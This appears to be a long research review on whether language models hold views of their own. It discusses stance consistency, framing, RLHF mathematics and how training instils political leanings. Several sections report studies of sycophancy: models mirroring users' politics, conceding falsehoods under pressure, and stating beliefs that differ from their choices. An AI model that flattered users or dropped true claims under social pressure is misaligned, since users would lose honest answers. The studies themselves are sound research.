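An open question can also keep a model from revealing its view. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) compared several phrasings and found that asking a model to describe the range of opinions suppressed its own stance as much as asking what experts agree on. For several models, a user's confident claim drew out more of a stance than a polite request for one. These results are a reason not to treat a balanced survey of the arguments about cannabis as proof that the model has no view.

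In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) used role-play to try to move models past neutral answers. They took eight models through 20 scenarios, each with a conflict, a choice between loyalties, a deadline, and an outcome that involves a sacrifice. Other models rated how firmly each reply committed to a stance. The average was 3.08 out of 5 for a direct political question and 4.47 across the four stages, while the models' political lean hardly changed. But the researchers ask the model to name its "non-negotiables", so a firm answer is partly a result of following instructions. Answers in the later stages also varied more when the researchers reworded the scenario. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't separate the model's values from those of the character it is playing, so the firmer views may be the character's rather than the Assistant's.

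### Rewording, and what chance alone would do

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, from women's rights to the Kashmir dispute, wording the question about each issue three ways. Every model changed sides at least once. Mistral-7B, a small model, changed sides on 11 issues, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 each did so on one.

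These counts mix the effect of wording with the effect of chance. The researchers' total number of responses works out at one answer per wording, and they set the temperature to 0.9, which leaves plenty of room for chance. Suppose a model has a usual stance on every topic, and each answer independently matches that stance with probability p. The three answers agree if all of them match it or none does, so

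P(all three agree) = p³ + (1 − p)³.

With p = 0.9 this is 0.729 + 0.001, or 73%. The other 27% of topics, 6 or 7 out of 24, will show a reversal even if the wording makes no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed sides on 7. Solving the formula for p gives about 0.81 for Mistral's 11 reversals and nearly 0.99 for a single reversal.

The assumption that p is the same for every topic is false. Eight of the nine models changed sides on Kashmir and none did on equal rights for women, so a single score per model doesn't show which topics it answers consistently. The remedy is to ask each wording many times. If a model answers yes to legal cannabis in 18 of 20 runs under one wording and 17 of 20 under another, chance explains the difference, but if the second figure is 6 of 20, the wording affects the answer.

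Some rewordings also carry a political message. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" while keeping the policy question the same. The swap reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the models with public weights and 4.2% for the three commercial ones. Individual models also differed widely. In the multiple-choice format, the rate was 20.9% for GPT-6 Luna and at most 0.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5. On average, the answers moved towards the politics of the words, which random variation would not produce. They moved further when the question contained a premise, such as pressure on public services, but this is weaker evidence that a model lacks a steady opinion, since a premise can be a reason to answer differently.

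Researchers can send such a message by accident. Many studies build their questions from templates, inserting a topic into a slot such as "give me a description of". *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared templates with prompts that a language model wrote to resemble real user requests. Human raters found these prompts about as realistic as genuine ones. On a scale from −2 (climate action is urgent) to +2, GPT 5.4 mini scored −1.63 on supposedly neutral requests for information when they were built from templates, and −0.39 when they were realistic. The templates inserted the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model apparently took to imply that the problem was serious. Across all 18 neutral settings, the average distance from neutral was 0.48 with templates and 0.07 with realistic prompts. A researcher who used only templates would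 have attributed to the model a leaning that came largely from the question.

A model that writes a one-sided article on request is following an instruction, so asking it for a leaflet in favour of legal cannabis reveals little about its own view. Chalkidis found the most polarised replies in response to such requests.

Reversing the claim exposes a tendency to agree. When Alali and colleagues did this, stances changed in 27 of the 216 combinations of model and topic, 8 of them in Mistral and none in GPT-4o. Osman and colleagues found that DictaLM never opposed a post from any political group they reported on. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which larger models were generally steadier but all remained sensitive to the order of the options. Alali and colleagues always named the parties to a dispute in the same order,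 so they can't rule out a preference for the side named first.

### Other languages and other users

Some of the clearest reversals came from translation. For disputes between countries with different languages, Alali and colleagues found that the stance changed with the language in 36.7% of cases. In the dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. They suggest that the model draws on what speakers of each language have written. However, what looks like an effect of language can be an effect of wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's economic score on the Political Compass, a 62-item questionnaire, shifted by 2.125 points between languages with the official wording and by −0.031 with a paraphrase. An investigator should therefore use several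 wordings in each language. The question must also have the same subject in each language, because "should cannabis be legal?" asked in Portuguese may reasonably lead to an answer about Brazil.

Facts about the user can also change a model's answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues attached invented user biographies to their survey questions. Race, gender, age and education made little difference, but stated ideology shifted the answers of every model they could assess. The gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6.

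A user can tell a model her political identity, by saying she is a conservative, or her opinion, by arguing for a conservative policy. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of each separately. They wrote 450 political dilemmas and showed 13 models a neutral news item about each one. The item appeared alone, with a description of the user's political type, with an opinion that gave no hint of the user's identity, or with both. Judges rated the replies on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

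Models whose replies shifted most in response to a user's political identity tended to shift least in response to the user's stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). For Llama-3.3-70B, the gap between replies to right-wing and left-wing users was 4.6 points when it was given only the user's identity and 10.3 when it was given only the opinion. For Kimi K2.5, the identity gap was 15.8 points, and its replies moved away from stated opinions. When a user described as a committed conservative voiced a left-wing opinion, Kimi's replies still moved 6.9 points to the right. Identity and opinion together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The exact sizes are uncertain because the judges' scores matched human ratings only moderately (a correlation of 0.63 on a sample of 100).

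The identity result is stronger evidence against the claim that the model has a view of its own. The opinions in this experiment came with arguments drawn from the news item, so a model that moved towards them may have responded to the strength of those arguments. A label such as "committed conservative" contains no argument about energy policy, so a model that changes its verdict in response to the label is moving towards what it predicts such a person thinks.

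A test that only paraphrases the question would miss much of the variation in a model's answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the context in which a model was deployed significantly shifted its preferences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing.

### Arguing back

Nogueira and colleagues tested 13 models on 38 topics, with another model playing the user over five turns. The user was undecided, in favour or against. In one version the user kept asking for the model's opinion, and in the other it argued without asking. The researchers counted a model as mirroring on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent.

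The median model mirrored the user's view on 50% of topics when users asked for its opinion and 79% when they argued. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figure rose from 34% to 95%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were both classified as favouring the legalisation of recreational cannabis when users asked, but neither was when users argued. Some models even conceded points against vaccines and evolution.

Two models mirrored the user much less often. Kimi K2 did so on 32% of topics when users asked and 24% when they argued, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 5% and 8%. Haiku's low rates overstate its steadiness, because on about a fifth of the topics it argued against both the supporter and the opponent, so its position there depended on the user's just as much as if it had agreed with both.

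Single results from this test are unreliable. When the researchers repeated 148 conversations with identical settings, they got the same verdict in only 79% of them. The medians are more reliable because they combine results from many topics.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 to give up claims that nobody should abandon in conversation, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. Over 20 turns, the user appealed to friendship, accused the model of just repeating its training data, and exploited whatever it had conceded, but offered no evidence against the claim. Every model eventually endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgement. The newer models resisted longer and often rejected the appeals to friendship, but gave way to general sceptical arguments about whether they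 could know anything.

This standard is severe because Sokol and colleagues ran each script five times and recorded a failure at any turn where at least one run gave way, so a model had 100 opportunities to fail on each claim. If the turns were independent, a model that held firm 99% of the time would still fail at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The turns are not independent, since each follows from the last, but the calculation shows how every model could give way at some point while usually holding firm. How the models gave way is more informative, because they tended to hold a claim while they had a rebuttal and drop it when they ran out. A person who can't answer a sceptic normally goes on believing that the Earth is round, but Sokol and colleagues did not put people through the same script, so this contrast remains a prediction.

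### Yielding to pressure and being persuaded

A model that never changed its answer would pass every test described so far, but it would fail Grace Helton's requirement that a believer can respond to strong counter-evidence. Sycophancy means shifting towards the user's view because the user holds it, so judging whether a shift is sycophantic requires knowing its cause. *FIGS* (2026), which tests models in long conversations, uses a distinction from social psychology between people's reasons for agreeing with others, and scores resistance to pressure separately from willingness to update on evidence.

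*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) puts the first requirement formally. Let π be the model's distribution over answers, Q the question, C the relevant evidence and P the pressure, such as an assertion of authority. A model is independent of pressure if

π(answer | P, C, Q) = π(answer | C, Q)

for every level of P. It must also respond when C changes, since a model that ignored everything would satisfy the equation perfectly.

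*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests this with factual questions. After the model's first answer, the user names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, supplies a reference note containing real evidence, or states the note's content as their own opinion. A good reasoner ignores a challenge that comes without evidence and responds to the evidence whether it is presented as a reference note or as the user's opinion.

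A low rate of yielding may only show that a model rarely changes its answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models factual questions along with suggested answers that contradicted their own, half of which were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 appears much less sycophantic, but it was also far less likely to accept a good correction. Instructions not to defer to the user reduced both kinds of change.

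Shapira and colleagues conclude that models often treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. As support, they report that telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. This counts against a deliberate attempt to please the person reading, but training could still have taught the model to agree regardless of who is reading.

Opinions are harder to test this way because there is no agreed correct answer on cannabis. An investigator can instead vary the quality of the arguments. One user merely insists on prohibition, another gives an obviously bad argument for it, and a third cites strong evidence of harm. The investigator then presents the same arguments in an unsigned note, and also tries an equally good set for legalisation. If only the strong arguments change the model's opinion, and they change it about as much in the note as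 when a user makes them, persuasion is a better explanation than deference to the user. The model should also move back towards its original opinion when the investigator reveals that the evidence was fraudulent.

Two studies bear on this question, but neither settles it. Nogueira and colleagues took 200 cases in which a model had taken a side when talking to an undecided user, and had other models argue for the opposite side. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the model's verdict in 71% of cases, and the much weaker Sabiazinho-4 did so in 59%. When the model had started out neutral, the gap was about half as large (84% against 77%). Better arguments therefore seem to matter more when the model already holds a position, though even the weaker arguer succeeded more than half the time. Alali and colleagues found that a brief argument for the other side changed the model's stance in 45 of 216 combinations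 of model and topic, while brief arguments for both sides changed it in 37. Opposing arguments of similar strength should largely cancel out, so many of these changes were probably due more to the new form of the question, or to chance, than to persuasion.

### How much steadiness to demand

People's survey answers also depend on how a question describes the issue. The political scientist James Druckman and others have documented these framing effects, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues modelled their premises on them. If no voter could meet a standard, a model's failure to meet it would not set models apart from people. The fairest comparison would be to give people and models the same questions, rewordings and arguments, but none of these experiments included one.

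Without that comparison, how steady we expect the answer to be should depend on the change and on how sure the model says it is. Swapping synonyms or reordering the options gives no reason to change sides. A person who is 80% sure that cannabis should be legal would say yes almost every time after such changes, and a model that writes "80%" should too. Someone at 52% might waver. Loaded words and new premises may reasonably affect how strongly the model puts its case, and good arguments may change the verdict. The user's political label may affect the tone or the choice of examples, but it should not change the verdict.

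Chalmers suggests that each conversation with a model has its own views. If so, an investigator can test whether one of those views is steady only by rewording the question later in the same conversation. But the model can then read its earlier answer and repeat it, so a consistent answer is weak evidence if the earlier one obviously settles the reworded question.

A steady answer also doesn't have to be the model's own. In Alali and colleagues' test, DeepSeek supported the Chinese government's position on Tibet, the South China Sea and the building of artificial islands, and none of their methods changed its answers. Either a deeply held opinion or training that rewarded one answer to those questions would produce that result.

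## Allowing for what training taught the model to say

Training can teach a model to deny having an opinion as well as to state one. Developers publish descriptions of some of the behaviour they train for, so an investigator can compare a reply with those descriptions before treating it as evidence of what the model thinks.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls for different kinds of answers to different questions. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If a user asks whether slavery should be legal, it should clearly say that slavery is wrong. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should simply say yes. The examples don't include cannabis, but whether it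 should be legal is a question much more like the one about euthanasia than the other two. A model that followed these rules would not say yes to legalisation by default.

The document pairs sample questions with replies that OpenAI labels as compliant or as violations. When a user asks "Do you believe in affirmative action?", OpenAI accepts "I don't have any opinions on that", followed by an offer to present different perspectives. It also accepts a reply that begins "Hmm, I believe that it's a complex topic" and then gives both sides. But if the company that builds an application on the model tells it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the compliant reply is a flat no with an argument, and "I don't have any opinions on that" is a violation. So whether the model denies having opinions or states one depends on an instruction that the user may never see.

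In a sample reply for users who insist that the model pick a side, the model says it is tossing an imaginary coin, which lands on "YES". Researchers who force a model to choose an option on a questionnaire may be collecting answers like this.

OpenAI justifies its neutrality rule by saying that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, which the assistant should respect. This reason for keeping quiet applies whether or not a model has opinions. In the same document, OpenAI says that the assistant has no personal opinions, but lets it affirm, when a user asks about its principles, that it cares about human well-being and truth. OpenAI treats confident claims that the model is conscious and confident claims that it isn't as equally wrong, and asks the model to say that the question is open to debate.

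Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. A doctor who doesn't discuss elections with patients usually has political views, so this rule leaves open whether Claude has any. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer cultivating good judgement to strict rules. They say the document plays a crucial role in training, but Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

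These documents change, so an investigator needs the version that was current when the developer trained the model. OpenAI introduced a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version rests on faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and drops much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, but regretted that OpenAI had cut back material under the heading "love humanity". The 2025 version had allowed the assistant to say that it loves humanity. If later models stop saying so, the edit could explain it even if the models' values have not changed.

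### How far models comply, and what a denial is worth

Models follow their developers' rules most of the time. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's model followed its company's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Each of these models judged its own responses. The models are now out of date, as are the rules, which include Anthropic's 2023 constitution and Google's 2022 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow.

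OpenAI has since published higher figures. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 prompts covering 225 points of the Model Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts don't reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters. An overall score also can't show how often a model stays neutral on a question like cannabis.

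Automated judges can also apply a rule too literally. Under one of OpenAI's rules, models should prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice. The judges in SpecEval failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life. Even when the judges are right, compliance doesn't show why a model gave the approved reply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

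A reply is evidence that a model lacks an opinion only if a model without one is more likely to give that reply than a model with one. Effective training can make the two almost equally likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with no view on cannabis says "I don't have any opinions on that" 92% of the time, and that a model with a view says it 88% of the time. An investigator who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely should, after reading the denial, put the chance that the model has no view at

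0.92 / (0.92 + 0.88) = 51%.

The denial moved the estimate by one percentage point. The same reasoning applies when a model claims to have an opinion. If a developer's instruction would make almost any model answer "no" when asked whether it supports affirmative action, that answer is very weak evidence about this particular model.

A reply that breaks a rule the model was trained to follow is more informative than one that obeys it. If a model keeps favouring legal cannabis in ordinary conversations after its developer trained it to stay neutral, the neutrality rule can't explain those replies. The model might still be repeating a pattern from its pretraining text that later training failed to remove, so the replies don't show that it holds the view.

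### How preference tuning changes the reply

Preference tuning is one way to make a model follow such rules, and a simple piece of mathematics shows what it can do to a stated opinion. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives each reply a score, to predict which of two replies raters will choose. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards for replies a and b, then

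P(a rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

When two replies have equal rewards, the probability that raters choose each one is 50%. With a gap of 1, raters choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, they choose it 88% of the time. Only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. Let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving reply y to a prompt, and π(y) the tuned model's. Training looks for the π that maximises

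average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The best solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the quantity to be maximised as β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from this solution. Z doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the total is highest when the divergence is zero. Real training only approximates the solution, but the formula shows which way it pushes. Each reply keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

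Suppose a model gives a view on cannabis 70% of the time and declines 30% of the time. Raters prefer declining, with a reward gap of 1, and β is 0.5. Tuning multiplies the weight of declining by e^(1/0.5), or 7.39, which turns 0.3 into 2.22. The weight of giving a view stays at 0.7. The tuned model therefore declines

2.22 / (2.22 + 0.7) = 76%

of the time. It has learned nothing about cannabis. The calculation contains no argument or evidence about drug policy, only the raters' preference for one kind of reply.

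Other choices by the developer would make the same model look very different. It would decline 54% of the time with β at 1 and 96% with β at 0.25. If the raters had preferred a clear position by the same margin, the model would decline only 5% of the time at a β of 0.5, and it could look as if it had firm opinions.

Tuning can also hide a leaning without removing it. Suppose that before tuning the model said yes to legal cannabis in 50% of its replies and no in 20%, and that raters rewarded both answers equally. After tuning, it says yes in 17% and no in 7%, so the ratio is still about five to two. An investigator who counted only the replies that take a side would recover the original leaning. But tuning also changes the ratio if raters prefer one answer. If "yes" earned a reward 0.5 higher than "no", tuning would multiply the ratio by 2.7, to almost seven to one.

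### When tuning makes a model more sycophantic

The same formula shows when tuning increases agreement with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied prompts in which the user reveals a false belief. Let A be 1 if the reply endorses that belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here (their β is the reciprocal of this one), tuning changes the rate of agreement by

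Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z.

Tuning increases sycophancy exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when the original model's agreeing replies have a higher average weight e^(r/β) than its other replies.

When every reply either agrees or corrects the user, the change equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the original rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. Replacing agreement with declining gives the earlier example: 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 1) / 2.92 = 0.46, which is the rise from 30% to 76%. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the original model almost never agrees or almost always does. A model that practically never says the Earth is flat offers tuning very little to amplify.

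Light tuning increases agreement if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than corrections. Heavier tuning can reverse the result, because it favours the few replies with exceptional rewards. Suppose a model agrees with the user half the time and every correction earns a reward of 1. Most agreeing replies earn 0, but one in ten is charming enough to earn 4, so the average is 0.4. Light tuning, with a β of 4, reduces agreement to 48%, while heavier tuning, with a β of 1, raises it to 70%.

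Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the raters' choices, which determine the rewards. For each comparison between an agreeing and a correcting reply, they convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one into log-odds, then average the results. When the reward model can reproduce the raters' probabilities exactly, agreeing replies get higher rewards on average if and only if the average log-odds are positive. This average can be negative even when raters favor agreement in most comparisons, if they overwhelmingly reject it in a few.

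Raters who like replies that support the user will reward a "yes" to someone who wants cannabis legalised and a "no" to someone who doesn't, so this bias doesn't have to favour either side of a debate. Collecting prompts from both sides won't remove it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistaken belief. If they often share that belief, models should become more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own questions, but this is a conjecture.

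Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several replies from a model that hadn't been through preference tuning and kept the one with the highest reward. This favours well-rewarded replies, as tuning does, without changing the model. Generating more replies made the selected reply more likely to agree with the user on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely where correction had.

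The reward gap therefore predicted the direction of the change, but for most prompts it favoured correcting the user. These questions had right answers, which raters who value accuracy have a reason to reward. Raters have no correct answer to reward on cannabis, so a preference for agreement could have more influence there, though this experiment didn't test that.

Developers can also train against sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues calculate that subtracting β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing reply is the smallest correction that stops tuning from increasing agreement on a given prompt. A model that resists a user's pressure may have learned to do so from a penalty like this one, without acquiring any view of its own.

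### Sycophancy before preference tuning

Many researchers have blamed preference tuning for sycophancy without testing models from earlier stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) tested three small models whose developers had released versions from every stage. The first test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user objected. The second measured how often a model sided with the user when it was told the user's background and beliefs and asked for an opinion, with 50% being neutral. The third measured how often a model flattered people, for instance by validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise, in conversations such as requests for advice.

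| Test | Model | Base model | After imitation | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
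| Flatters the user | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference tuning, which raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Flattery rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of imitation, the stage in which a model learns from examples of good replies. But after imitation, all three models were less likely to abandon a correct answer than their base models were.

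The base models already sided with the user's opinion more than 70% of the time. This may be because, when a passage describes someone's politics and then asks a political question, the most likely continuation is the answer that person would give. Such agreement can arise without any reward for pleasing people. The largest late increase on this test, 11.7 points for Olmo 3, came after preference tuning, during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. That stage is supposed to reward correct answers rather than agreeable ones.

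Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's activations when it agreed with a user and when it didn't, and averaged the differences to get a pattern associated with sycophancy. They then measured how strongly each set of training examples produced this pattern. Imitation and preference data produced it about equally strongly, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many imitation examples as preference examples. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from the imitation stage.

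This part of the evidence is weaker for Olmo 3. Adding the pattern to the activations roughly doubled the sycophancy scores of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 in open-ended replies, but barely changed Olmo 3's. Preference data can also reinforce the pattern, because in all three cases the replies that raters preferred produced it more strongly than the replies they rejected.

The main weakness of the study is that many of the imitation examples were written by other models that had themselves been preference-tuned. A preference for agreement could have started with raters, passed into a large commercial model, and reached Olmo 3 through that model's writing. Yang and colleagues can't rule this out, because the companies that made those models don't publish their training data.

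The results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, who give a condition under which tuning amplifies sycophancy but don't claim that it always does. If rewards favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others, the overall rate of sycophancy can rise or fall. A rate that is already high also has little room to rise. SmolLM3 sided with the user in 91.8% of cases both before and after preference tuning.

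### Training a view in and passing it on

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly controlled the opinions in the training data. They chose survey questions that most members of one group of Americans, such as Democrats, answered differently from most members of another, such as Republicans. They rewrote each question 25 ways and built 11 sets of examples, in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Then they trained three base models on these sets.

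Every model began with imitation. Some stopped there, and others went on to one or both of two further methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model produces several answers to a question and learns from the differences in their rewards. The researchers counted the questions on which the trained model matched each group's majority answer and calculated

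agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2).

If 70% of the examples came from Democrats and the score was above 0.7, the model had amplified the imbalance. When the test questions reworded material covered in training, this happened with every model, pair of groups and combination of methods.

The amplification remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, so it wasn't just the result of always picking the most probable option, which turns a slight lean towards an answer into the same answer every time. It was weakest in models whose training ended with GRPO, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, though their views still followed the mix in the data. A modest majority for legal cannabis among the training examples could therefore produce a model that almost always answers in favour of it, especially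 without reasoning first.

Training also affected answers to questions it hadn't covered, so the models had learned something more general than a list of answers. Their answers moved towards those of the group that supplied more of the examples, but less than on the covered questions, and the effect levelled off when that group's share went above about 70%.

To see whether a view could be removed, Liu and colleagues took models that already leaned towards one party and trained them on new mixtures of answers. With a second round of imitation, a roughly balanced mixture brought every model back to agreeing equally with both parties. DPO left much of the original leaning in place, and a model with an extreme leaning needed a clear majority of opposing answers. This is because, in the formula for preference tuning, the reward gap is zero if raters favour neither side, so the multiplying factors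 are equal and the model keeps the leaning it started with. With some methods, including GRPO, no mixture could bring certain models back to equal agreement.

Models with the same views also differed in how easily those views changed. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B models that leaned towards Democratic answers after two stages of training. Liu and colleagues either told them to disregard earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer, or scaled down the changes the last stage had made to their weights. The figures give the share of Democratic answers that switched to Republican ones.

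| Leaning after the first stage | Switched when told to | Switched when researchers scaled down the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

A model can follow such an instruction without changing its view, so the middle column partly measures obedience. Even so, the models in the bottom row hardly ever gave way in conversation, and an investigator who tested them only with prompts would have called their Democratic leaning very firm. But that leaning depended on a recent change to the weights, and much of the older Republican leaning returned when the researchers weakened that change.

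A model can also pick up a leaning from another model's work on an unrelated subject. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of teacher models with opposite leanings and had each answer 5,000 questions from a standard test of working out what pronouns refer to, academic subjects or school mathematics. They then trained smaller student models on the answers. None of the material asked for opinions, but the students' views differed in the same direction as their teachers' for every test, student model and pair of groups, even on survey questions that the teachers' own opinion training hadn't covered.

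The experiment shows that an investigator can't trace a model's view on cannabis just by searching its training data for passages about drugs, because the view may have come from a teacher's answers to questions about something else. It doesn't show how much opinion passes between commercial models, since the size of the effect varied and the teachers were research models deliberately given strong leanings.

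### The comparison with upbringing

We accept that adults raised in religious homes can have religious beliefs of their own, so it seems unfair to dismiss a model's opinions just because they came from training.

This is a good argument against dismissing trained opinions, but it doesn't make a trained statement good evidence of an opinion. If a teacher gives out stickers for saying that drugs should be illegal, a six-year-old who says it to get one hasn't told anyone much about what she thinks. Ten years later she may well hold the view sincerely, but by then she will have heard other opinions, perhaps known people who use cannabis, and had chances to change her mind. Her parents can also see whether she acts on the view when nobody is giving out stickers.

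A judge who declines to discuss drug policy almost certainly has a view on it, because most adults do, and listeners understand that the job requires discretion. They can't rely on similar background knowledge about models, since whether models have views at all is the point in dispute. A model's statement "I don't have any opinions on that" may also come from a professional rule, but listeners can't presume that there is an opinion behind it.

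How a view was acquired can also matter. Children absorb many attitudes without hearing an argument for them, but usually from people who hold and express those attitudes. The student models, however, picked up political leanings from answers to mathematics problems. A person who discovered that her views on cannabis came from her algebra homework would have a reason to reconsider them. If a model could learn the same about itself and still kept the view, that would be evidence that it doesn't hold the view for reasons, though many people also keep opinions after learning where they came from.

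But training may do more than teach a model which words to use. Askell and Carlsmith say that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. They worry that a model taught to always recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the user's interest, might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Liu and colleagues found that leanings spread to new questions, which also suggests that training can instil a general disposition. For an interpretationist, a disposition that predicts enough of what the model does is a belief, even if it came from training.

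An investigator can allow for training by looking for the view in places where training is less likely to have taught the model to express it. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, the investigator can start by asking the version from each training stage the cannabis question and seeing when the "yes" first appears. Developers of commercial models rarely release these earlier versions, so the investigator has to compare the reply with the published rules and count the yeses and noes among replies that take a side. The investigator can also learn more by setting tasks that the rules are unlikely to cover, such as choosing which of two equally good studies to put first in a briefing on cannabis.

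## Testing whether an inferred belief predicts the model's choices

If a model's view on cannabis affects only its answers to questions about cannabis, calling the view a belief adds no information beyond those answers. A man who says the ice on a pond will hold, but walks around the pond and calls his children back from the edge, probably doesn't believe what he said. Some beliefs never affect a choice, such as a belief about how many moons Mars has, but they would if an occasion arose, such as a quiz with a prize. An investigator can create such occasions for a model by giving it decisions that depend on the claim being tested.

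Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose two conditions that a stated probability should meet if it is to explain a model's decisions. It should guide action, so that the model's choices shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises. It should also include everything that the choices reveal about the outcome. Suppose a doctor puts the risk of heart disease at 20% for each of 200 patients but orders tests for only half of them, and that half turn out to be ill far more often than the rest. Her decisions drew on something that her 20% left out. If p is the stated probability, the condition is

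P(ill | p, action) = P(ill | p).

An agent that stated random probabilities and acted at random would also meet this condition, so the probability must guide the agent's actions as well.

Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four diagnostic tasks, asking for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the condition in the equation, though often by a small margin. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Choices clearly moved with the stated probability in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly violated the expected pattern in one. Even a perfect result would show only that the investigators had failed to refute the model's report, because a model that lied skillfully could also pass.

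### One number behind sixteen answers

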